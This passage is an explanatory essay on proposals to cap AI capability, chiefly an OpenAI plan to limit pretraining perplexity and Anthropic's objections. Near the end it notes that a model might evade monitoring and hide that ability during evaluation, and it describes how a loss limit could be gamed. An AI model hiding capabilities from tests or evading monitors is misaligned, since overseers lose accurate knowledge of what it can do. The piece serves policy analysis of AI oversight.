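People could also decide to keep machines below a certain level of capability. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed giving AGI some of the brain's limits, including limits on memory and speed, and perhaps some human biases. It considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because a machine could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia. Developers had passed that limit by 2020, when GPT-3 had 175 billion connections, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

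Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that limiting hardware isn't enough, because a machine no faster than a person might still think much better or buy more computing power online. They also argue that fully specifying the limits of human thinking is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for a person in conversation.

Interest in such limits grew again in the fall of 2026. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at a conference of AI executives, researchers and officials thought it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become, though they offered few details. Newton suggests that developers could restrict the use of AI in AI research, or limit how much compute a system gets and how many copies of itself it can run. But no one can enforce such rules across companies and countries.

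On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The proposal would apply even to AI that shared human aims. They write that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

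Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

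OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects the next set of new abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47% and would next reach about 50%. A few percentage points can separate models with very different abilities, so a limit would have to be set precisely.

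Developers could get around a limit on compute by making their algorithms more efficient, but a limit based on perplexity would not have this weakness. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a much better basis for a slowdown.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He objects that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses anything the model learns later through reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.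 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is less capable.

Kaplan also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and −ln 0 is infinite, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

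Kaplan's most worrying objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think today's models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, then help build more intelligent successors despite the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or somebody broke it.

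Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a requirement to show adequate safeguards could stop a company that lacked them. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, the limit would depend on each company's willingness to stop.

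Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the most closely related to danger, but it may be the hardest to measure, because a model that was good at it might hide this ability during the test.
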